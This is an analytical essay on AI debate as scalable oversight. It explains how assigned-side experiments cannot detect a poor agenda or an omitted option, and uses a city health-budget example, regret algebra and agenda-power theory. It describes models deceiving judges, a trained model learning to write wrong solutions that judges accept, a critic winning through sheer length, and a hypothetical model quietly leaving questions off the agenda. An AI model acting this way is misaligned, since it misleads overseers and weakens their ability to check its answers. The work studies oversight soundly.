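# Errors in framing and choosing questions that AI debate with assigned sides does not reveal

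## AI debate, assigned sides and who sets the question

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer alone. Two AI models, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model and who decides which debater wins. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. They hoped that a model that learned to win before a sensible judge would also learn to give true and useful answers.

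Debate is meant for tasks that people can neither do nor check. People can show a model how to label a photograph, and they can judge a robot's backflip even if they could never program one. But a long technical answer may contain a flaw too subtle for its reader to find, which makes the reader's approval of little use as a reward. An opponent as able as the model that wrote the answer can point out the flaw, so the reader only has to assess the objection. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of giving reliable feedback to systems more capable than the people checking them.

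### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

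The judge also needs instructions, for instance to favour whichever agent said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can stop after the second rule, so the model can answer a user's question without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii mid-debate, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The judge sees only that line but can treat it as evidence about the rest of the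 tree, because both players had a strong incentive to choose their best moves.

All of this depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

The question itself arrives from outside, at the first rule, and none of the later rules can change it. The mathematics makes this easy to see. Let H be the judge, modelled as a quick procedure that returns a yes or a no, and let q be the question. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if

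∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement x such that, whatever reply y Bob makes, the judge still says yes. Longer debates add more alternating quantifiers, one for each statement. Every quantifier ranges over something a debater can say. Nothing ranges over q, which stays a fixed input throughout. The main theorem of the paper concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in that class there is a quick judge before whom optimal play, over a polynomial number of statements, produces the right answer. That is a strong result about answering q, and it has no bearing on whether q was worth asking.

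In another of the paper's examples, the question is "Should we interview Eve?", and the debaters have Eve's résumé and links to past work. A good debate will bring out whatever in that record counts for or against an interview. If a much better candidate was never considered, neither debater needs to mention that, and "yes" may still be the correct answer.

The rules let debaters decline a question in one way. An agent may admit ignorance, and the judge should reward it if it can also show that the ignorance is justified, for example because Bali and Alaska are too different to rank with confidence. But this option only addresses how hard a question is, and many easy questions are the wrong ones to ask.

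Irving and colleagues did worry about values, but they focused on the judge's bias. They wondered whether arguments could move people away from mistaken moral views, and they asked for experiments on moral questions with a biased judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, also lists debates over value-laden questions among future tests, again with the aim of overcoming the judge's bias.

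### Where assigned sides came from

In the 2018 design, the debaters choose what to argue for, so nobody has to defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues thought this an advantage over a courtroom or a debating society, because no player has the job of fooling the judge and the training does not explicitly teach deception.

If both debaters pick the right answer, an observer learns little about whether a liar could have won. So in the first experiment, Irving and colleagues decided in advance which player would be honest and which would lie. The players saw an image of a handwritten digit, and in the main version each declared which digit it would argue for. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. If the honest player can beat any liar under these conditions, honesty is the best strategy, and a well-trained agent should end up honest. For a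 version with human players and pictures of cats and dogs, they recommended choosing the sides at random, since both people might otherwise tell the truth.

In an assigned-side debate, each debater learns which answer to defend before the argument starts. This format began as a device for experiments and became the usual one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue over the meaning of short stories that the judge had not read, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models on both sides in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their notation, the dataset is a list of triples (q, a₁, a₂), each a question with two candidate answers, and a match is (D₁, D₂, J), two debaters and a judge. The dataset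 therefore fixes the question and both answers before the debate starts.

The triples also guarantee that one of the two answers is right, because a researcher put it there. The stories' questions originally had four possible answers, and both teams kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cut a wider range of multiple-choice tests down to the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. A city council or a hospital has no guarantee that the right answer is among the two being debated.

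Some researchers have since moved back towards free choice. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. In their version, the first debater defends the answer the same model would give if asked directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) went further and let the second debater agree with the first. They did not want models to defend positions the models believe are false, partly because forced advocacy can make the single-adviser format, debate's usual comparison, look worse than it is. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one player solve a mathematics problem and the other critique the solution. The critic has no rival answer to defend, but it still gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution.

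There are still decent reasons to assign sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater one of two statements about a scientific or technological development and required each to argue in line with a broader stance on the topic. They feared that without this requirement, models tuned to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, leaving the judge with only one argument.

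These formats give debaters quite different amounts of freedom over their answers, but in all of them the question comes from a dataset or from the researchers.

### Why both debaters are usually the same model

Debate works only if the players are about equally strong. If Alice is far better than Bob, Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The simplest way to match them is to use one model for both, with the same weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) and different instructions. Training a model against itself, called self-play, also gives it an opponent that improves at the same pace, and by 2018 this method had produced superhuman players of Go and chess. Irving and colleagues also considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make the two one agent competing against itself.

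Most later work follows this pattern. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes debate as training a model to win against a copy of itself. The training code sketched in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* uses the same debater as both debater A and debater B. Khan and colleagues define a judge's accuracy over matches between copies of the same model. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a single model plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles.

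There are exceptions. Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between different models to rank them by persuasiveness. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four different models argue over moral dilemmas and other contested questions.

When both debaters are copies of the same model, they are equally skilled at arguing. But they also share the same sense of what is important, and assigning them opposite sides changes only the answer each one defends.

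### Amplification, where the Questioner has a name

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes amplification, a method related to debate that is more explicit about where questions come from. A person facing a question too hard to answer alone writes a smaller question that would help, and a copy of the model answers it. After several rounds, the person combines the answers to answer the original question. The model is then trained on the results so that it learns to give these answers directly. The process then repeats with the improved model and harder questions.

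Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, which they divide into three roles. The Questioner breaks a question into sub-questions, the Answerer answers them, and the Checker works out the final answer from those answers. The Answerer roughly corresponds to a debater and the Checker to the judge, but the Questioner has no exact counterpart in debate. In the basic scheme, it learns by imitating sub-questions that people write rather than by competing against an opponent, though they suggest that one could also train it adversarially.

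Someone does a similar job in debate, at least for the top-level question, but the five rules don't name that role. Christiano and colleagues are more explicit about the responsibility. They write that the system's designer has to choose carefully which questions the model trains on, because that choice affects how the model uses its capacity. They also expect that people might one day delegate finding useful sub-questions to a sufficiently sophisticated model. They note that combining the answers usually involves "both facts and value judgments", and choosing the questions presumably does too.

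### The agenda, and a health budget

The agenda is everything fixed before the debate starts: the question, its wording, the options, their order and any sub-questions. The question setter is the person or model that fixes the agenda. The menu is the set of options that the debaters may defend. In the experiments above, the question setters were researchers and the people who wrote the test questions. When a model advises an institution, the model may well be the question setter.

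A value error is a mistaken weight or a blind spot in what a model treats as important. It differs from ignorance, because a model may know how many people in a city have dementia and what their care costs, and still give their interests too little weight. It also differs from deception, because the model sincerely believes its weighting is right.

Suppose a city asks a model how to spend the money left in its health budget, and the model gives too little weight to people who cannot speak for themselves. From the possible projects, it shortlists a website for booking appointments (A) and shorter waits for surgery (B). Home visits for people with dementia (C) would do more good than either, by standards the city itself would endorse. But most of that good would go to people the model gives too little weight, so it leaves C off the shortlist.

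The city asked how to spend the money, but the model's value error led it to change the question to whether to fund A or B. If the model had passed on the city's question unchanged, the 2018 rules would at least have allowed a debater to name C.

Two copies of the model now debate, one assigned to A and the other to B. The first argues that a booking website would reach nearly every resident. The second replies that a website treats nobody, and that people waiting for surgery are in pain now. Debate relies on lying being difficult, but that makes no difference here because neither copy has to say anything false. A city official judges the debate and chooses B. The official is right, since B is better than A, and would have been right if the copies had swapped sides. Neither the copies nor the official mentions dementia, and the money goes to surgery.

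## What assigned sides correct and where the correction stops

The city official in the health-budget example picked the better of two projects, and debate often leads a judge to the correct answer when there are two to choose from. Since 2023 researchers have compared judges who hear two opposed debaters with judges who hear a single adviser. The judges who heard debaters have usually done better, especially when the single adviser was wrong.

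### One adviser or two opponents

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model tries to persuade the judge unopposed. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback. The consultant is assigned the right or wrong answer at random, and the judge doesn't know which. With people in all the roles, judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 84% of the time, against 74% for judges who questioned a consultant, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A debater who tries this faces an opponent who can quote the missing passage. But when GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

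The questions came from a reading-comprehension dataset whose writers also supplied the answers. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every annotator with unlimited time got right. So careful readers agreed on each answer, and that answer was always one of the two options.

In 2024 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale, with language models in every role. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Five others had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, science, arithmetic and logic. The ninth combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of varying strength judged. These models are long out of date, but later experiments still build on the design.

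Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task. They acknowledge that this is a weak comparison, because their consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also had the judges answer alone. Compared with that, debate helped all but the weakest judge on tasks with an article hidden from the judge. On the other tasks it helped little or not at all, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

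The results for open consultancy and open debate are more relevant to a sincere adviser. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, as does the first debater in open debate. The model chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images. When it chose wrongly, judges in open consultancy were about as convinced as when it chose correctly. Judges in open debate caught the wrong choices much more often, but they also doubted some right answers that they would have accepted from a lone consultant.

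People seem to face a similar trade-off. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 participants to answer two-option questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

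These results are good evidence that opposition can correct an honest mistake about an answer. But even in open debate, the model had only two answers to choose from, and one of them was always correct.

### The experiments of 2026

Elasky and colleagues studied whether a weak judge can grade a stronger model accurately. The judge's verdicts would have to be accurate to serve as training rewards. One copy of the stronger model solves a problem, another copy agrees or disagrees with the solution, and the weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the first copy defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

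The judges were scored by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the solutions that deserve that verdict it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so a judge can't do well by approving every solution.

Adding the critic raised this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three of the five pairs of models. For one of the three, giving the judge simpler instructions reduced the gain to 7.3 points. The other two pairs showed no clear effect (+1.4 and −0.2). Where debate worked, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected right ones.

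In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less of the work themselves once they had a critic. One judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A plausible explanation is that debate works only when the critic finds something the judge would miss and the judge then checks it, but this needs more testing because there were only five pairs.

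The problems came from programming contests and a published puzzle set, so people outside the study had written them. The model could write any solution, which gave it more options than picking between two listed answers. The judge could only call a solution correct or incorrect, and every solution is one or the other, so the right verdict was always available.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 narrow subjects, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one session and said which statement they believed before and after it.

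In the basic debate condition, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance would produce, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate moved 21% of judges from the false statement to the true one and only 4% the other way. Accuracy rose most among people who had started with a false belief about the wider topic, from 20% to 44%, but was still worse than guessing.

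Adding an opponent helped model judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also dropped, from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could have been chance.

Here the researchers wrote the questions themselves, and every pair included a statement they took to be true. They had not asked experts in each field to check the statements. If one of the "true" statements was mistaken, a judge who recognized the mistake and rejected the statement would have been marked wrong.

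Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on the judge's verdicts, with and without a critic. Without the critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training directly on the known answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. The questions were competition-style mathematics problems, each with a reference answer, and a correct verdict was always available to the judge.

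Debate doesn't remove all of the judge's errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. When one side used rhetorical devices such as jargon, extra length or fallacies, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. These devices had already swayed at least one of six language models in a pilot, so ordinary arguments would probably have less effect. But a sincere model can also be long-winded, and length alone can matter a great deal. In early runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. They later limited it to 150 words or fewer.

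The detective stories came with solutions. Each debate was about two suspects, the culprit and the innocent person whom readers of the story had most often suspected. No participant had to judge a debate about two innocent people.

### Why these experiments can't detect a bad agenda

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy against an answer key, which only covers the questions as written. For example, a key can include which suspect committed a crime, but not whether the police should have spent the week on a different case. A judge can therefore get an excellent accuracy score on pointless questions.

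The experiment by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues could not show the effect of omitting the right option, because every question included it. If they had started from questions with four options and kept two at random, the right answer would have remained in only about half of the questions, and no judge could have got more than that right, however good the debates were. They had no reason to do this, because they were studying judges. But high accuracy in such an experiment is not evidence that a city's own shortlist is any good.

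The need for an answer key also affects which subjects researchers study. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues left business ethics out of a general-knowledge test because its questions lack clearly right and wrong answers. Carro and colleagues considered using contested questions but decided against it because, they argue, a debate might change people's minds without showing that anyone's judgment had improved. One of their pairs of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned them, and the false one is that it funded research and then lost interest. A legislator would have more use for a question about whether the ban was wise, but that question doesn't fit the experiment.

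These choices are sensible for measuring accuracy. Problems arise when people apply the results to decisions about values, where hopes for debate are high. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight. Those tasks have no answer key, and nobody has checked the answer options in advance.

Ambiguous wording is a partial exception, because it can show up in the results as a judge's mistake. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 12 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had won by interpreting it to suit that answer. All six count as judge errors in the accuracy figures, though much of the blame belongs to whoever worded the questions.

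Elasky and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. In earlier experiments, when judges read a debate, they approved 90% of the solutions that the tests counted as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The tasks themselves were largely the cause. In one, the instructions called for a list of dates from a start date to an end date, "inclusive", so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the automatic test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten dates and the judge approved, so the test counted all of them as wrong.

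They then reviewed the whole set, using the debates to help locate problems, and found that 552 tasks had instructions with more than one reasonable reading. So debates can help someone find a badly worded question, but the judge couldn't report one because the only verdicts were "correct" and "incorrect". Reviewers fixed the tasks outside the debates by comparing the instructions with the tests and a reference solution. For the list of dates, they changed the instructions to match the test, which made the task consistent but didn't settle whether a user would have wanted nine dates or ten.

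### Separating the menu from the choice

A little algebra shows how much a correct verdict can be worth when the menu is poor. Let O be the set of all options open to the city and M the menu, which is a part of O. Let v(x) be the true value of option x by standards the city would endorse, and let c be the option that the judge chooses. Regret is the value the city loses by ending up with c instead of the best option in O:

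regret = max over O of v − v(c).

Adding and subtracting the value of the best option on the menu splits this into two parts:

regret = [max over O of v − max over M of v] + [max over M of v − v(c)].

The first bracket is the menu loss, the value that was already out of reach before the debate began. The second is the choice loss, the value lost when the judge doesn't pick the best option on the menu. Neither can be negative, because every option on the menu is also in O and the judge chooses from the menu.

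Debate can only reduce the choice loss. The arguments influence c, and c doesn't appear in the menu loss.

The experiments above are a special case of this formula. If the right answer has a value of 1 and every wrong answer has a value of 0, average regret equals the judge's error rate, because the right answer is always on the menu and the menu loss is zero. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, average regret was 0.26 with a consultant and 0.16 with a debate. Accuracy measures all of the regret on a test like this, but only the choice loss in a city's decision.

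Suppose that in the budget example, the booking website (A) is worth 4, shorter waits for surgery (B) are worth 7, and home visits (C), which the model left off the menu, are worth 10. The menu loss is 10 − 7 = 3. The choice loss is 7 − 4 = 3 if the official picks the website by mistake and zero if the official picks surgery. An official who errs 30% of the time has an average choice loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

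| How often the official errs | Menu loss | Average choice loss | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (without debate) | 3 | 0.90 | 3.90 |
| 5% (with debate) | 3 | 0.15 | 3.15 |
| Never | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

Debate has removed five-sixths of the choice loss, a very good result for an oversight method, but only 19% of the regret. Of the 3.15 that remains, 3 comes from the menu. The assumed fall in the error rate, from 30% to 5%, is also larger than in the experiments. With the error rates that Michael and colleagues measured, regret would fall from 3.78 to 3.48.

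The menu matters so much here that an official who picked one of the three projects at random would do as well, on average, as one who never makes a mistake about A and B. The random pick has an average value of (4 + 7 + 10) / 3 = 7, and the correct choice between A and B is also worth 7.

These proportions depend on the numbers. Let m be the menu loss, d the difference in value between the two options on the menu, and e and e′ the error rates before and after debate. Then the share of regret that debate removes is

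d(e − e′) / (m + de).

If home visits were worth 7.5 instead of 10, the menu loss would be 0.5 and debate would remove 54% of the regret. If they were worth 37, debate would remove about 2%. Debate is therefore well worth having for a city whose shortlists are usually nearly as good as the full range of projects, but it doesn't change the menu loss in any of these cases.

Other ways of improving the verdict have the same limit. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of groups of three people by majority vote, and accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Three officials might well choose between A and B more reliably than one, but they would also miss C.

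The official sees reason to be confident because the arguments for surgery were better, the official weighed them properly, and a second look would confirm the verdict. This is good evidence about the choice loss but not about the menu loss, which could be zero or very large without changing anything the official reads.

### Swapping sides

A common precaution is to run the debate twice. In the first run, one copy of the model defends the website and the other defends surgery. In the second, they swap sides, or the same arguments appear in the opposite order. If the judge favours the first speaker, or if one debater is better at arguing, each option gets that advantage once.

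Swapping can address a bias that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in their judges, who often preferred an answer because of its position, and more so in debates than in the other formats. But running every question in both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, and they concluded that randomising the order was enough. Carro and colleagues used both orders, which turned their 100 subjects into 200 debates. When the debaters are copies of one model, a swap has little difference in skill to even out, so it mainly counters the effects of order.

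Suppose the official errs 40% of the time when the website's defender speaks first and 20% of the time when surgery's defender does. Regret is then 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 in the first order and 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 in the second, for an average of 3.9. The menu contributes 3 to each figure, and the rest is choice loss. If the two runs produce different verdicts, the official learns that the order mattered and can reconsider. That might reduce the choice loss, at best to zero, which would still leave the 3 from the menu.

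Exchanging sides can't change the menu loss, because both runs use the same question. The copies trade A and B, but nobody argues for C, however many times the debate is repeated. Replacing one copy with a different model might remove some errors the copies share, but if the new model also has to defend A or B, the city still can't end up with C.

Two matching verdicts give the official more reason to think that surgery beats the website. They are more reason to fund surgery only if the best project was one of the two, so they can be a little misleading if the official treats those conclusions as the same.

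### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation assumes that all options can be compared on one scale. A city might reasonably doubt that dementia care and shorter waits for surgery have values of 10 and 7 in any common unit. Without one, the sizes of the losses mean nothing, but the main point still holds if the city can rank the options. If it would prefer C to B and B to A, a debate between A and B can't result in C, the option it would most prefer.

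Some options may be impossible to rank against each other. The useful test is then whether the menu includes at least one option that no omitted option clearly beats. A menu of only surgery and the website fails, because the city would endorse home visits over both. If home visits and surgery were impossible to rank, the menu would pass, and it would be hard to say that the city had lost anything by choosing surgery.

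The formula separates two kinds of loss, but in practice an official can't use it to measure the menu loss. In the example, O has three members with known values. A real city could spend its money in thousands of ways, and nobody has a list of them all with their values.

The other assumption is that debaters may defend only the options on the menu and the judge must choose one of them. If a debater could instead propose home visits and the official funded them, the choice loss would be 7 − 10 = −3, which would cancel the menu loss and bring regret to zero. The limit therefore comes from the rules about what debaters may defend and what judges may choose, and a question that allowed other options would not have it.

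Assigned-side debates usually enforce those rules strictly. Carro and colleagues told their debaters they could not concede or abandon their assigned statement, and asked the judges to choose Statement 1 or Statement 2. A debater who raised a third possibility would have used some of its 100 words on an option no judge could choose.

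## Choosing which questions are debated

Even a complete list of possible projects would only help the city with the question it asked. Before anyone lists options, someone has to decide that the council will spend an afternoon on the leftover health budget rather than something else. If a model makes that decision, an error in its values can affect the choice of question as well as the choice of options. The error is harder to notice in the choice of question, because an omitted question leaves no debate for anyone to read, while a poor list of options at least produces one.

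### How a question goes missing

Suppose the city's model also chooses which health questions the council debates each year. As before, it sincerely gives too little weight to people who cannot speak for themselves.

The model may leave out a question worth debating. Many people with advanced dementia can't report pain, so the city would have good reason to ask whether its care homes give them enough pain relief. If the model never proposes this question, nobody has rejected it, so no earlier draft will show that it was removed.

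The question may also be on the list but too far down. Suppose the model scores each question by how much good an answer would do, and the council has time for those that score above 60. The question about pain relief deserves 80. If the model gives care-home residents 70% of the weight they should have, the question scores 56 and the council never reaches it. If the question had deserved 200, it would have scored 140 and the council would still have reached it. The questions most at risk are therefore those that are important, but not overwhelmingly important.

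The easier question of whether a practice works can also replace the harder question of whether it should be done. Suppose some care homes give sedatives to residents who wander at night, and the council needs to decide whether they should. The model proposes a debate on whether sedatives reduce falls. Researchers can count falls, and two debaters can argue honestly about the evidence. But the residents never agreed to take the drug, and a debater who mentioned this would be off the point. If the judge correctly decides that sedatives reduce falls, the council may take the verdict as approval for using them.

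Debates also take time, so someone has to choose which decisions need one and which the staff can settle alone. If a model makes this choice, it might class shorter visiting hours in care homes as an administrative detail, and the hours would then change without anyone having argued against the change. One such mistake may do little harm, but if it comes from an error in the model's values, the model will probably repeat it in many other decisions.

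### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose 100 health questions deserve a debate in a given year. The model selects 40 of them, and the judges decide 38 of those correctly, or 95%. On the other 60, the city continues its existing practice. The city does the right thing on 98 of the 100 questions if that practice is always right, and on 38 if it is always wrong. The judges' accuracy is 95% in both cases and in every case in between.

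More generally, let s be the share of questions that the council debates and a the judges' accuracy on them. The share of all questions on which the city does the right thing, R, then satisfies

sa ≤ R ≤ sa + (1 − s).

The distance between the two limits is 1 − s, which doesn't depend on a. Perfect judges would move the limits to 40% and 100%, still 60 points apart. If some questions matter more than others, the same formula holds when s is the debated questions' share of the total stakes and a is the judges' accuracy weighted by those stakes.

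Choosing the 40 questions at random wouldn't solve this, because the council still wouldn't have debated the other 60. The 95% would then be a fair estimate of how well the judges would do on those 60 if the council debated them.

Judges' accuracy can rise even as the choice of questions gets worse. Judges will probably be more accurate on whether sedatives reduce falls than on whether care homes should use them, because researchers can count falls. A model that keeps replacing questions about what should be done with questions about measurable effects will make its judges look more reliable.

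### Power over the agenda

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they studied city government. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl investigated who held power in New Haven, Connecticut. He roughly measured a person's influence by how often they successfully proposed an important policy or vetoed someone else's.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this captures only half of what power is. People also have power if they can sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from coming up in public. They wrote that when this kind of power works best, it can't be identified with any decision on a specific issue.

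Dahl concluded that a citizens' commission in New Haven was virtually powerless because it had neither proposed nor vetoed anything in its dealings with the mayor. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike, which would leave the same record of decisions. Similarly, a year without a debate about care homes might mean that the homes are well run or that the model never raised the subject.

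In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They did not think this was always deliberate. In their 1962 article, they suggested that a dominant group may be unaware of its dominance because nobody has seriously challenged it. This is close to the case of a sincere model with a value error.

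The comparison isn't exact. In their 1963 article, power requires a conflict in which one party gives way because it fears a penalty, but the city's model threatens nobody and gains nothing by leaving out care homes. In both cases, though, accepted values and procedures can prevent a grievance from ever becoming a question for decision.

Bachrach and Baratz also answered the objection that no one can observe a nondecision, since it is something that did not happen. They said researchers can instead observe latent issues, which are grievances that have not become public questions, and the "mobilization of bias", E. E. Schattschneider's term for the values and procedures that keep such grievances down. Their example came from Vidich and Bensman's study of "Springdale", a pseudonym for a small town. The school administrators there kept quiet about serious complaints, so no vote ever went against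 them. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town decided everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders had a professional background.

Debnam (1975) argued in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept of nondecisions had not become a useful tool and required nothing that ordinary studies of decisions couldn't supply. He also objected that it failed to separate covert control from a general bias in the community. That confusion matters less with a sincere model, which exercises no covert control. The difficulty of observing nondecisions is more serious. Researchers could learn about the Springdale complaints because the administrators had them and could describe them. Someone with advanced dementia can't tell a researcher which question the city should have asked. Relatives and nurses might, but the people most affected by this model's value error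 are also the least likely to leave evidence of it.

Models are easier to study than towns in one respect, because a researcher can run a model many times, change its instructions and count the questions it produces.

### Research agents that chose their own questions

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let a research agent choose what to study. The agent, running on gpt-6.1-sol, received no topic, only a broad hint about societal problems it could study with open data. In each run it listed recent technologies, looked for problems in other fields that they might help with, and wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions. It checked these for known faults, such as having no public record that could confirm the answer, then scored them and chose one. A second model, gpt-6-astra, criticised the top five. The agent then did the study and wrote a paper. Fujimura reports five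 runs, a pilot and four that followed a preregistered plan.

The 77 candidates covered nine fields, from the environment (17 questions) to cultural heritage (3). The final choices were much less varied. Four of the five studies used the same kind of public data, yearly numerical summaries of satellite images. The agent had put one such dataset, AlphaEarth, on its list of technologies in every run, although no run had access to the others. The last two studies also used the same inventory of American wetlands.

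Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure and partly to the model. The agent needed a recent technology with public outputs and a public record to check its answers against, and only a few well-documented resources offer both. In one run it dropped its second-highest-scoring question, about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't get access to the software. The narrow choice of data is therefore not evidence of a value error, but it does suggest that requiring checkable answers can pull an agenda towards subjects that are already well documented. For example, a city with the same rule would probably hear much more about waiting times than about unrecorded pain.

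The studies also replaced harder questions with easier ones. Each paper does state that it measured agreement with published labels or forecasts, not the real-world outcome that motivated the study. The last one, for example, tested whether satellite data could match wetlands that had the same label in the inventory, which doesn't show how wet they are.

The second model's criticism improved the studies but never changed which question the agent chose. Across the five runs, the second model made 119 points, and the agent accepted 89 of them at least in part. The procedure did not allow the agent to adopt or reject a question because of the second model's rankings, or to take up a new topic it suggested, so it is hard to tell whether criticism would otherwise have affected the choice of question.

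Small changes in the instructions may have had more influence. Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs, and changes to one or two sentences coincided with large shifts in subject. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the same model mostly proposed questions about computer systems. When a hint about societal problems replaced the field, 14 of its 15 candidate questions were about societal problems. In a run with Claude Opus 5.5, the instructions described the readers as future AI research agents, and 16 of 19 candidates were about AI behaviour or research practice. In another run with gpt-6.1-sol, seven of 15 candidates were about storage, compression and similar matters, which resembled the limits the agent was working under.

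Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, and sometimes the model, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a sentence. The main series is also small, with one research model and no control group. Fujimura had already seen three of the later results when deciding to count the pilot.

Two other AI models reviewed the final papers. Their average scores for correctness were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but they scored the papers lower for novelty (3.0 and 2.2) and generality (2.6 and 2.0). In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Nobody has compared these scores with human judgments yet.

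### Goals in an alchemy game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people under more controlled conditions. The task was a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions, guessed which two or four ingredients it needed and in what order, and found out whether the guess was right. Players could pursue any potion as often as they liked. The game ended with a test on all six potions, which the human players had not been told to expect.

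The study used data from 175 people and ran each of five models 50 times. One model, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments to make it imitate people.

| Player | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Correct recipes for chosen potions | Correct recipes on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
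| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

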